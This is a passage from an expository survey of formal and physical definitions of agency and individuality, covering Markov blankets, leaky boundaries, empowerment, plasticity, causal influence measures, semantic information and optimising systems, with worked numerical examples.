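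Using paths helps with the problem of loops. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that someone who knows the boundary's entire history, including the membrane's state a second ago, can treat it as a known outside force acting on two separate systems. This works when each part of the boundary responds to only one side, as in Friston's division. But Beck and Ramstead's more general equations allow one boundary variable to respond to both sides. Knowing that variable's history can then create a dependence between the inside and the outside, just as hearing the alarm linked the fire to the battery. Using paths also doesn't by itself show that the inside infers anything.

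### From a blanket in a model to a boundary in the world

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Pearl's blankets are features of a model that help a scientist decide which variables can be ignored, but writers on the free energy principle often treat them as real boundaries of organisms. The paper argues that this step needs separate philosophical support because the mathematics doesn't justify it.

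Critics can object to many claims in the literature. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) claim to show in *The Markov blankets of life* that any living system has a Markov blanket. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* states that organisms generate and maintain their blankets, which need not coincide with the organisms' physical boundaries.

Whether the cell's receptor is a blanket depends on the model. In a model with three variables, for the nutrient, the receptor and the inside, it is. If a biologist adds outside temperature, which affects the inside through the membrane, the receptor is no longer a blanket, although the cell hasn't changed. The biologist could restore the blanket by adding the membrane's temperature, but this would be a modelling choice, made because the biologist already thinks of the membrane as the boundary.

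Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They say that a blanket shows that a system can be divided in a certain way, "and nothing else", and that calling something an object has no special metaphysical significance. They also acknowledge the complaint that blankets are everywhere. If each point in a material interacts only with its neighbours, every point has a blanket at every moment. This weakens the argument from local interactions, because the locality that makes a cell likely to have a blanket also gives one to any lump of fluid.

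### Boundaries that leak

Exact independence is a strict standard, since almost every real boundary lets something through. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition of "boundaries" that measures the leaks. He divides the world into the same four parts as Friston. If a prime marks the next moment, the leakage inward and outward in one step is

$$\text{infiltration}=I(x',a';\,y\mid x,a,s),\qquad \text{exfiltration}=I(y',s';\,x\mid y,s,a).$$

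Infiltration is the information that the present outside gives about the next inside and active states, beyond what the present boundary and inside already give. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Critch combines both over time. The boundary is a perfect screen if both are zero and a good one if they are small.

Suppose the nutrient seeps through the membrane in one step out of ten and sets the state of the cell's interior regardless of the receptor. The infiltration is then about 0.006 bits per step. If this happens in half the steps, the infiltration rises to about 0.11 bits per step. An all-or-nothing test would not distinguish these cases, because the receptor is not a blanket in either.

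Measuring leakage in each direction separately is useful because the two can differ a great deal. A one-way mirror, for example, lets people inside a room watch the street without being seen from it. Somebody still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and the number of bits may be a poor guide to harm. If a fatal poison gets through the membrane in one step out of a million, knowing whether this happened provides only about 0.00002 bits per step, far less than the harmless seepage of nutrient.

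### Agents that move

A Markov blanket over physical variables has trouble marking the boundary of an agent that can go to different places. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made this argument and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. In the example, a causal graph has one variable for each square of a floor at each moment. A mouse stands in the middle and goes left or right depending on where it smells cheese. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in this graph. If it encloses only the squares on the left, it misses the mouse whenever the mouse goes right. If it encloses both routes, it also encloses empty floor, so no fixed set contains the whole mouse and nothing else.

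Finding out which way the mouse went doesn't solve the problem, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone observes the outcome. The problem arises for things that respond to their surroundings, which includes nearly everything that people call an agent, but not for an object with a predictable path, such as a glider crossing an otherwise empty grid. One could draw a different graph with a single variable that represents the mouse wherever it goes. But whoever drew that graph would already have identified the mouse, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

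Another researcher replied that the variables don't have to be squares of floor and can instead be quantities defined on top of the physical model, such as the temperature of the mouse's skin or the light falling on its fur. These quantities have a value wherever the mouse goes, and knowing that they form a blanket doesn't reveal where the mouse is. Demski agreed and withdrew the general claim, because the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into the underlying causal graph.

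This answer creates two problems. In a causal graph, arrows show which parts of a boundary carry influence inward and which carry it outward. Quantities defined on top of the graph may have no such arrows, so it can be unclear what the agent's inputs and outputs are. Also, the temperature of a mouse's skin is a good variable, but the only obvious way to define it is to first say what counts as the mouse.

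### Finding blankets that change

Beck and Ramstead offer an algorithm that tries to find the moving object and its boundary together. It takes measurements of many small parts over time and gives each part a label (inside, boundary or outside) that can change from one moment to the next. A part can't go directly from outside to inside without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm also looks for a few large-scale variables that summarise what the parts with each label are doing. These variables follow

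$$\begin{pmatrix}y'\\b'\\x'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{yy}&A_{yb}&0\\A_{by}&A_{bb}&A_{bx}\\0&A_{xb}&A_{xx}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y\\b\\x\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.$$

The two zeros prevent the inside and the outside from influencing each other directly. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the large-scale variables and estimating those variables from the labels, and it adjusts the rules as it runs.

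Allowing blankets to move creates even more possible blankets, so Beck and Ramstead need a way to choose among them. They prefer the division that gives the simplest good description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the result with the best score for fit and simplicity.

They tried it on four simulated systems. One was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball hits a row of hanging balls and the last one swings out. Two others were a burning fuse and the Lorenz attractor, in which a point circles one of two centres and switches between them chaotically.

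| System | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | The moving balls | Balls passing on a collision, very briefly | The balls nearly at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | Moving balls on one side | The balls nearly at rest | Moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the flame | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
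| Lorenz attractor | The point when near one centre | The point when switching | The point when near the other centre |

An older method that looks for a fixed blanket found a single object centred on the middle ball of the cradle, regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm's two results fit how people tend to see the toy, either as one pendulum or as two groups of balls that move in turn.

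The fuse is the most impressive case. In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas is always streaming through it, and critics had used flames as counterexamples to the whole approach. The algorithm followed the flame along the fuse, and the inside label disappeared when the flame went out. But the large-scale variable for the inside mostly tracked the heat released, while the variable for the outside tracked the flame's position better. Some runs also gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object, though these scored worse.

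The fourth system was a cloud of particles that organises itself into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore counted the membrane as two objects, one before and one after it changed form. In the Lorenz system, the algorithm labelled the only point as inside at some times and outside at others. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase, which is reasonable, but it means the labels can mark kinds of behaviour as well as things with boundaries. An observer looking for agents would need another way to tell the two apart.

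The algorithm is also limited in practice because it assumes that the large-scale variables follow linear rules and don't affect how the labels change. Beck and Ramstead say that, as a result, it can divide a system sensibly but can't be relied on to predict what the system will do. They plan to relax these assumptions.

### Rocks have blankets too

A rock's surface screens its interior about as well as a membrane screens a cell. Heat and blows reach the inside only through the surface, and the temperature inside carries information about yesterday's weather. Friston recognized that such a screen doesn't distinguish living things from rocks. He suggested that living things might be those whose Markov blankets vary least, but then noted that a petrified stone also varies very little. He added that living things keep moving through different states while returning to a limited number of them.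 This excludes the stone but not a pendulum clock, which also moves repeatedly through a limited set of states.

A blanket also does not show which side the agent is on. Beck and Ramstead point out that a full record of the boundary's behaviour contains the environment's policy as well as the system's. As with the interface in reinforcement learning, swapping the labels of the two sides would make the cell's surroundings count as an agent that acts on the cell.

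## Agency as a pattern of information flow

A Markov blanket shows where the dependence between two regions stops, but not whether either region is doing anything. Other proposals measure information flow. Some measure the flow from a system's past to its future to identify what holds together as a unit, while others measure the flow across the system's boundary to determine how much it and its surroundings influence each other.

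### Units that carry information about themselves

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of processes that carries information about itself from its past into its future. The definition is meant to help recognise living individuals without looking for membranes or reproduction, as a visitor to another planet might have to. An ant colony could qualify, even though most of its workers never reproduce.

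Let $S$ be the present state of the candidate system, $E$ the present state of its environment and $S'$ the system's next state. There are two ways to divide up the information that $S$ and $E$ jointly give about $S'$:

$$I(S,E;S')=I(S;S')+I(E;S'\mid S)$$

$$\phantom{I(S,E;S')}=I(E;S')+I(S;S'\mid E).$$

In the first line, everything the system's own state predicts is counted as the system's contribution, and the rest as the environment's. The second line counts the environment's contribution first. The two differ because the system and the environment may hold some of the same information.

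Krakauer and colleagues use three of these terms to define three kinds of individuality. Organismal individuality, $A^*=I(S;S')$, is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Colonial individuality, $A=I(S;S'\mid E)$, is how much the system's present state improves that prediction for someone who already knows the environment's state. Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed this quantity in 2008 as a measure of autonomy. Environmentally determined individuality, $nC=I(E;S'\mid S)$, is how much the environment's state improves the prediction for someone who already knows the system's present state. It is high for a vortex driven by a temperature gradient.

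The table applies these measures to systems with two equally likely states.

| What determines the system's next state | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own present state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An environment that stays the same 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Whether the system matches a random environment | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third system just copies its surroundings, but its state is fairly predictable because the surroundings change slowly. Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of two coupled units, and they interpret it as adaptation to the environment. But a stone whose temperature follows the seasons would also have a high $A^*$. Its autonomy $A$ would be zero, which seems more reasonable.

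In the fourth system, neither side predicts the next state alone, but together they determine it completely. Both $A$ and $nC$ count this joint effect in full. Krakauer and colleagues therefore divide the information further, into parts that are unique to the system, unique to the environment, shared by both, or present only in the combination. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how to calculate these parts.

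The biological labels are also less certain than the equations. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, identified colonies by a high value of $A^*-A$. The fourth system scores −1 on that measure and 1 on the later measure.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding an individual's boundary by adding variables to the system one at a time and checking whether its individuality rises. But they also show that $A^*$ and $A$ never fall when the system grows, so their method, taken literally, makes the whole world the best individual. They say that a precise boundary would require a penalty on size, which they don't supply. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* adapts the approach to groups of species. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future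 better than any of its parts does and if any addition makes the prediction worse. This criterion requires a score that can fall when the group grows.

### Patterns in space and time

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani look for units among particular patterns instead of fixed sets of variables. A pattern specifies the values of certain cells at certain times. It counts as a unit if it is more probable as a whole than its parts would be if they were independent, however one cuts it up:

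$$\min_{\pi}\ \log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}>0.$$

Here $x$ is the pattern, $\pi$ is a way of cutting it into parts, and $x_b$ is one of the parts.

Suppose a cell is on or off with equal probability and keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. The pattern "on, then on" has probability 0.45, but it would have probability 0.25 if the two states were independent. The pattern's integration is therefore $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or 0.85 bits. The pattern "on, then off" scores −2.3 bits, so it isn't a unit. If we add a second cell that is independent of the first, the combined pattern scores at most zero, because splitting it between the cells loses no information.

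Since a pattern can include different cells at different times, this method can follow a glider across the grid or a mouse across the floor. It also finds a great many units. For example, the cell that stays on for three steps is a unit, and so is each two-step piece of that pattern.

Two gliders of the same shape have the same description, so comparing their descriptions can't show that they are separate things. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) proposes disturbing one of them to tell them apart, since the disturbance changes that glider's future but not the other's. The method also follows individuals as they split and merge, as Biehl's case of two colliding gliders requires.

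Being a unit is only part of being an agent. A rock, for example, is a very well integrated pattern but not an agent. The next measures concern what a unit can do.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control a system has over what it will later observe. They treated the world as a communication channel. The system "sends" actions, the world "delivers" a later state, and empowerment is the channel's capacity, meaning the most information that the actions could carry. In the form that *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives for $n$ actions from state $s$, it is

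$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_{t+n}\mid S_t=s).$$

Consider a system on a grid that can move in four directions and stays in place when a move is blocked. If the result of every move is certain, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of squares the system could end up on.

| Position | Possible squares after one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits |
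| Against one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent next to one wall still has four possible outcomes, because the blocked move leaves it where it is. In a corner, two of the four moves are blocked and have the same result, so there are only three outcomes. Choosing among the four moves with equal probability would carry only 1.5 bits, and reaching the maximum of 1.58 requires choosing the blocked moves less often. The gap between positions widens when more moves are counted. Two moves can lead to nine squares from open floor (3.17 bits) but only six from a corner (2.58 bits).

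Unreliable actions carry less information. The mouse on ice from Kenton and colleagues' example slides to the side it chose with probability 0.75, so its empowerment is 0.19 bits. Its empowerment would be the same if it slid to the wrong side with probability 0.75, since it could choose the opposite move.

Empowerment describes what a system could do, whatever it actually does. A mouse that never moves has as much of it as one that runs around. The formula also makes the system choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a doctoral thesis of 2011, Capdepuy allowed it to react to what it observes along the way, and replaced mutual information with directed information:

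$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term is what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed.

### Plasticity

Agents also respond to the world. In their paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues measure this by turning the arrow around. The plasticity of a system $\lambda$ is the largest amount of directed information that can flow from its observations to its actions in any of a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$:

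$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} I(O\to A).$$

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" extends directed information to observations and actions from different periods, so it can measure effects such as that of early experience on later behaviour. A system that always does the same thing or follows a fixed timetable has zero plasticity, because its observations don't affect its actions.

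Abel and colleagues define agent and environment symmetrically, so a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. As Alice wins chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which increases her empowerment and therefore Bob's plasticity, his capacity to be influenced by her.

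They also prove that a system can't have the maximum of both at once. The information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the record of actions and the record of observations. That total can't exceed what either record can hold, so over the same $n$ steps

$$\mathfrak{E}+\mathfrak{P}\le n\,\min\{\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2|\mathcal{O}|\},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. With two of each, ten steps allow ten bits in total.

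In Abel and colleagues' example, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the right end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light except what it has just done. In the rooms between, the lever partly controls the light, so the mouse can both influence the light and learn from it.

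The limit applies only to a particular system in a particular environment over a single period. A system can learn first and act later, and one that uses little of its capacity may be able to do more of both. The theorem therefore mainly constrains systems that are already near the maximum.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The thermostat meets this criterion, even when it is wired to an air conditioner. A frozen policy also meets it if its actions depend on its observations, although Kenton and colleagues would generally exclude such a policy. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures how much observations influence the policy instead of single actions, and a frozen policy would score zero on this variant.

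The proposal is also too strict for deterministic environments, where the system's own actions fix everything it will observe. Its observations then give it no new information, so its plasticity is zero. A chess program playing against a perfectly predictable opponent would not count as an agent, however carefully it answered each move. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring plasticity from the standpoint of a system with limited memory, to which a deterministic world can look random.

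### Null cases for false control

Two unreviewed preprints from 2026 use such measures in small artificial worlds. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) requires an agent to meet three conditions. It must be able to stay in a safe condition using feasible actions, its large-scale description must remain stable while the underlying details change, and its feasible actions must have positive empowerment over something outside it.

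Tsiokos includes two null cases, where a sound measure of control should be zero. The first is a system that changes over time but has only one action. Its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two or three steps. In the second, an external schedule determines what happens next and the system's actions have no effect. An observer who mistakes the schedule for the system's action calculates an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gives 0. These cases are a useful check, but they don't show which model of an unfamiliar system is correct.

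The main test system moves left or right around a ring and has a budget it can use to repair random damage to itself. In one version, the effect of a move depends on its timing, so the order of moves matters. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits with or without this dependence, but over two steps the dependence raised it from 1.12 to 1.66 bits. In another version, making the moves more reliable raised the two-step median from 0.73 to 1.34 bits, as one would expect of any channel with less noise.

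The result about repair is weaker. Tsiokos reports that allowing repairs reduced the share of unstable labels in the large-scale description from 1 to 0. But in a later comparison in the same preprint, that share is 0 without repair and 0.33 in the full system. The labels also include the position on the ring, so steady movement counts as instability, as it would for an animal walking in a straight line.

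### Influence in both directions

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) measure influence by randomised intervention. Their main test system is a ring of 210 cells that are each on or off. The candidate agent is ten neighbouring cells that follow one rule, and its environment is the other 200, which follow another. After 64 steps, the researchers toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip a single cell, and compare the next 32 steps with and without the flip.

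Because the rules are deterministic, the coin toss carries one bit to any cell that the flip changes and none to the others. LuValle and colleagues can therefore measure the influence by counting changed cells. They call the outward influence $X$, the inward influence $Y$, and the share of a disturbance that persists inside the region $S$. To measure $S$, they hold the environment to its undisturbed course, so that an effect can't leave the region and come back. They combine the results as

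$$C=S(X+Y),\qquad D=S(X-Y),$$

where $C$ measures the overall coupling and $D$ shows which direction dominates.

Among 2,000 pairs of rules, 1,625 had some coupling. Influence was mainly outward in 725 of these and mainly inward in 900. Coupling is evidently common in systems that nobody would call agents. One simple rule, used both inside and outside the region, performed no task but had a coupling of 0.12, more than five times the average of the 2,000 pairs.

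LuValle and colleagues also prove a minimum information flow for a regulator that must respond correctly to an unpredictable coin toss. The signal can pass only from the sensor to an internal state, then to an action and then to a result. If the regulator errs with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, each link must carry at least $1-h(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. A regulator that is right 78.8 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.25 bits at every link.

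### Influence without a goal

The theorem shows that information is necessary for this kind of regulation. LuValle and colleagues compare two controllers to show that it isn't sufficient. One takes the action its internal state calls for, and the other always takes the opposite action. With the same errors at each link, the two have identical scores for influence in both directions, but the first succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent. Levine's rewired thermostat is a familiar version of the second controller.

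No calculation from those scores can distinguish the two. This is a serious objection to treating influence in both directions as agency, because that definition omits the norm that Barandiaran and colleagues required, by which a system's activity can succeed or fail. Under Abel and colleagues' proposal, even a rock in the sun could be an agent if an observer treats the heat it receives as its observations and the heat it gives off as its actions. The rock slightly warms the air, which warms it in turn, so influence runs in both directions.

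Tsiokos replies that the measure was never meant to be a theory of goals. A system can have a lot of control but no goal, or pursue one goal persistently with very little control. LuValle and colleagues likewise claim only a necessary condition. To test whether the information in a channel matters to a system, they propose checking whether cutting the channel makes the system less likely to survive. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that these measures can only rule systems out as agents, for example those that can't affect anything.

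### Correlation and intervention

Observed information can also suggest influence where there is none. If two people in separate houses listen to the same comedy programme, one of them on a delayed broadcast, the laughter of the person who hears it first predicts the other's very well. Transfer entropy, a common measure of how much one system's past helps to predict another's next state, would be high if the observer didn't know about the programme. But making the first person laugh would have no effect on the second.

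Correlation can also miss real control. A perfect thermostat turns the heater up on cold days and down on warm ones, so the room stays at 20 degrees. The heater's output is then uncorrelated with the room's temperature, even though it controls that temperature. Someone who set the heater at random would see the temperature change with its output.

Intervention is the natural remedy for both errors, but averages can still hide an effect. LuValle and colleagues describe an output that depends on whether the experimenter's coin matches a second, hidden coin. Changing the first coin always changes the output, yet the mutual information between them is zero. The experimenter can detect the influence only by holding the hidden coin fixed or observing both coins together.

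### The boundary as an input

Most of these measures require someone to draw the boundary first. Tsiokos says that the preprint assumes the interface between the system and the world. LuValle and colleagues impose a division into regions of ten and 200 cells, and the width of the smaller region can affect the result. For one pair of rules, influence was mainly inward when that region was six cells wide and mainly outward when it was twenty. Widening the region also gave more cells the inner rule, so it changed the system itself as well as the observer's description of it.

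LuValle and colleagues suggest drawing many plausible boundaries around the same system and checking whether the results agree. They haven't tried this, and they point out that agreement wouldn't be enough, because an inert system is equally unresponsive whichever boundary one chooses.

Another response is to find the units first and then measure their control. Integrated patterns are the best candidates for these units, since they can be identified without choosing a boundary in advance. But measuring empowerment and plasticity requires actions and observations, and identifying a pattern gives only its shape. To calculate the empowerment of a glider, for example, we would have to decide which of its cells count as its actions and what else it could have done with them.

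## Agency and intelligence as physical processes

Measures of influence can give the same score to a controller that always does the right thing and one that always does the opposite, because they include no standard of success. Continued existence is a possible physical standard that applies to any object. A bacterium that swims away from food will starve, whatever anyone thinks its goal is. The best reason to start from physics is that experimenters can find out what keeps a system in existence without first attributing a goal to it.

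### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to maintain its own existence. They wanted a definition that would work for a rock, a hurricane, a bacterium or a sample from another planet, so they couldn't rely on natural selection, which would exclude anything that didn't evolve. One well-known account that does rely on it holds that a small black spot in a frog's field of view means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors to eat.

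Kolchinsky and Wolpert begin with viability, a measure of how well a system keeps itself in existence. If $X_\tau$ is the system's state after a time $\tau$, its viability is its negative entropy:

$$V=-H(X_\tau)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A system that is certain to be in one particular state has a viability of 0, while one that is equally likely to be in any of four states has a viability of −2 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy because very few arrangements of a body's atoms are alive. They cite an estimate that an *E. coli* bacterium has about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements for every living one. A system that could be in almost any state is therefore very unlikely to be in a living one.

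Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, however. A mouse that is certain to end up frozen solid also has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure might not register a change from one to the other. An alternative measure is the probability that the system is in a living state, but then someone has to specify which states count as living.

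The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let both run, and measure how much viability falls. Complete scrambling replaces the joint probabilities $p(x,y)$ of system and environment at the start with $p(x)p(y)$, and leaves the laws that govern them unchanged. The loss of viability is the value of the information:

$$\Delta V=V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

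Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this to several examples. Moving rocks to different fields would hardly change how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean would make little difference after an hour. But moving birds to random places in the forest after they had hidden food would keep them from finding it, and more of them would die. Information is therefore valuable to the birds but not to the rocks or hurricanes. Its value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. The bacterium would live longer if it couldn't detect the food.

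A system may have a lot of information that it doesn't need. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system knows which one but also has 1,000 bits of information that don't affect its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would show that some of them matter, but not which ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, which makes some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system. They look for the partial scrambling that removes the most information without changing the system's viability. The information that remains is the semantic information, which in this case is 1 bit.

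They demonstrate the method with a simulated food-seeker on a row of five squares. It starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat from up to one square away. Since the food is equally likely to be on any square, the food-seeker has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, of information. But it can eat food on any of the three middle squares without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, on one of those three squares, or at the right end. These possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so distinguishing them takes 1.37 bits, and about 40 per cent of the food-seeker's information is useless.

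Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that autonomous agency comes in degrees, and that a system has more of it the higher it scores for semantic information, but they leave open which score to use. The number of useful bits includes information that harms survival as well as information that helps it, so the bacterium that flees food could score as highly as one that seeks it. The value $\Delta V$ is positive for the bacterium that seeks food and negative for the one that flees it, so it provides the standard of success that measures of influence lack.

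### A forager with a faulty sensor

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed around a square 100 units on each side, burning fuel, and dies when its tank is empty. The square contains about 1,000 pieces of food, each worth a tenth of a tank. Old food decays and new food appears at random. The forager collects any food within 1 unit and can sense food within 4 units. When it senses food, it turns toward it and moves in a straight line until it collects something.

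The researchers measured the forager's viability by its expected lifetime. They scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction it turned. At noise level $\eta$, the error is equally likely to be anything up to $180\eta$ degrees to either side, so each sighting provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the direction of the food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, starting the forager with its tank half full.

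A small error made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, but beyond a certain point its lifetime dropped sharply. The geometry explains where this happens. A forager that senses food at a distance of 4 will still pass within 1 of it if its error is no more than about 14.5 degrees. In general, if $r$ is the collecting distance and $R$ is the sensing distance, the threshold is

$$\eta_c=\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}.$$

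With these distances, $\eta_c$ is about 0.08, which corresponds to 3.6 bits per sighting. Runs with less noise than this lasted about 750 time steps on average, roughly 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. By the researchers' formula, a forager with a useless sensor, moving at the speed used for their main result, lives only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts.

The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or made it wander at random while it looked for food. This is good evidence that the method can identify how much information a system needs, at least where the answer can be checked by geometry. It is weaker evidence about what makes something an agent, because the researchers had already given the forager a sensor and a rule for using it. They suggest such thresholds might help explain how agents arise, but leave this to future work.

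The figure of 3.6 bits also depends on ignoring any small loss of lifetime and on applying the same noise at every distance. Even noise below the threshold makes the forager travel slightly further to reach its food. The researchers' lower bound implies that at the threshold it keeps at least about 96 per cent of its lifetime, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert's strict definition counts even a small loss. Nearby food is also easier to hit. Food at a distance of 2 allows an error of 30 degrees, which requires only 2.6 bits. Scrambling that took distance into account could therefore remove more information without making the forager miss.

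### Goals other than survival

Many things that people call agents pursue something other than their own survival. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns. A chess program doesn't run any longer if it wins, so information about its opponent's pieces has no value for its viability. Keeping a room warm doesn't help a thermostat last longer either, unless the cold would damage it.

One reply is that another goal can replace survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the scientist choose the viability function, and the same calculation would work with the probability of checkmate, for example. Information about the opponent's pieces would then count as useful. But this gives up the main advantage of starting from physics, because an observer now has to supply the goal. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as determined by the system itself. The system does determine how long their forager lives,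 but the researchers chose a long life as its goal.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that survival is a less arbitrary choice of goal than others because it applies to every physical system, and because a system that acts over a long period nearly always has to survive to achieve anything else. They also hope to derive viability from the states toward which a system and its environment tend to move. The point about long periods is true, but it shows only that survival is usually a useful means to other goals. A salmon, for example, has to survive until it spawns, but its survival after that is irrelevant to spawning.

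Anyone applying the method must also specify the system, the time period and the initial probabilities. If an observer counts the bird's hidden food as part of the system, the bird's memory of where the food is no longer counts as information about the environment. Over one minute, the memory would probably have little value wherever the observer drew the boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the boundaries and periods that give the highest scores, which might identify agents automatically. They leave this search, and the question of which score to maximise, to future work.

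### Systems that settle into a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers a system and its environment together instead of dividing the world into the two. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide set of starting states, called the basin, into a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so after disturbances. Mathematicians call such a target an attractor.

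A ball in a bowl meets this definition. Suppose the bowl is 20 centimetres wide and the target is a circle 2 centimetres wide at the bottom, which covers 1 per cent of the area. Wherever someone releases the ball, it eventually settles in the circle. It rolls back if someone pushes it partway up the side, but not if they push it over the rim. Flint uses a similar example, a ball in a valley, to illustrate that every basin has a limited extent.

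Strictly speaking, the requirement about disturbances is redundant, because by definition a ball that is still in the basin after a disturbance will return. The requirement is still useful in practice, because an experimenter can test it by pushing the ball to see how far it can go and still come back.

The definition includes things that few people would call agents, and it doesn't identify which part of an optimising system is the agent. This hardly matters for the ball, but it does for a heated house. The house as a whole is an optimising system because its temperature returns to 20 degrees whether it starts out cold or hot. Removing parts until the temperature no longer returns to 20 degrees doesn't single out the agent, since removing the thermostat, the heater, the fuel or the walls would each have that effect. Flint deliberately includes both the thing that does the optimising and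 the thing being optimised, so the definition can describe the house without separating them.

It is also unclear what makes one set of states smaller than another. The circle is small compared with the bowl, but the set of final states looks small only if we ignore individual atoms. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so in a closed system different starting states always lead to different final states. Friction stops the ball by turning its motion into heat in the bowl and the air, and the final positions and motions of their atoms still depend on where the ball started. The research page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

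### The energy cost of useless memory

The heat a system gives off can also show how efficiently it uses information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still et al., 2012) finds that a system also dissipates energy when it remembers information that doesn't help predict the future.

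They considered a system that responds to a changing signal from its environment. Its state $s_t$ carries some information about the present signal $x_t$, which they call memory, and some about the next signal $x_{t+1}$, which they call predictive power. When the signal changes, it does work on the system, and some of that work is lost for good. Still and colleagues proved that the average loss is

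$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{lost}}\rangle}{k_BT}=I(s_t;x_t)-I(s_t;x_{t+1}),$$

with information measured in nats. The wasted energy is therefore proportional to the memory that has no predictive use.

In this example, a molecule's state matches a signal 90 per cent of the time, and the signal has two equally common values. The table shows how the energy lost at each change depends on how predictable the signal is.

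| Chance that the signal stays the same | Memory (nats) | Predictive power (nats) | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 $k_BT$ |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 $k_BT$ |

The system also loses energy as it settles after each change, so the sum of these losses is a lower limit on the total. Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must predict, at least implicitly, to waste as little energy as possible. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) further argues that the second law of thermodynamics pushes systems toward such efficiency, though it grants that this might seem paradoxical.

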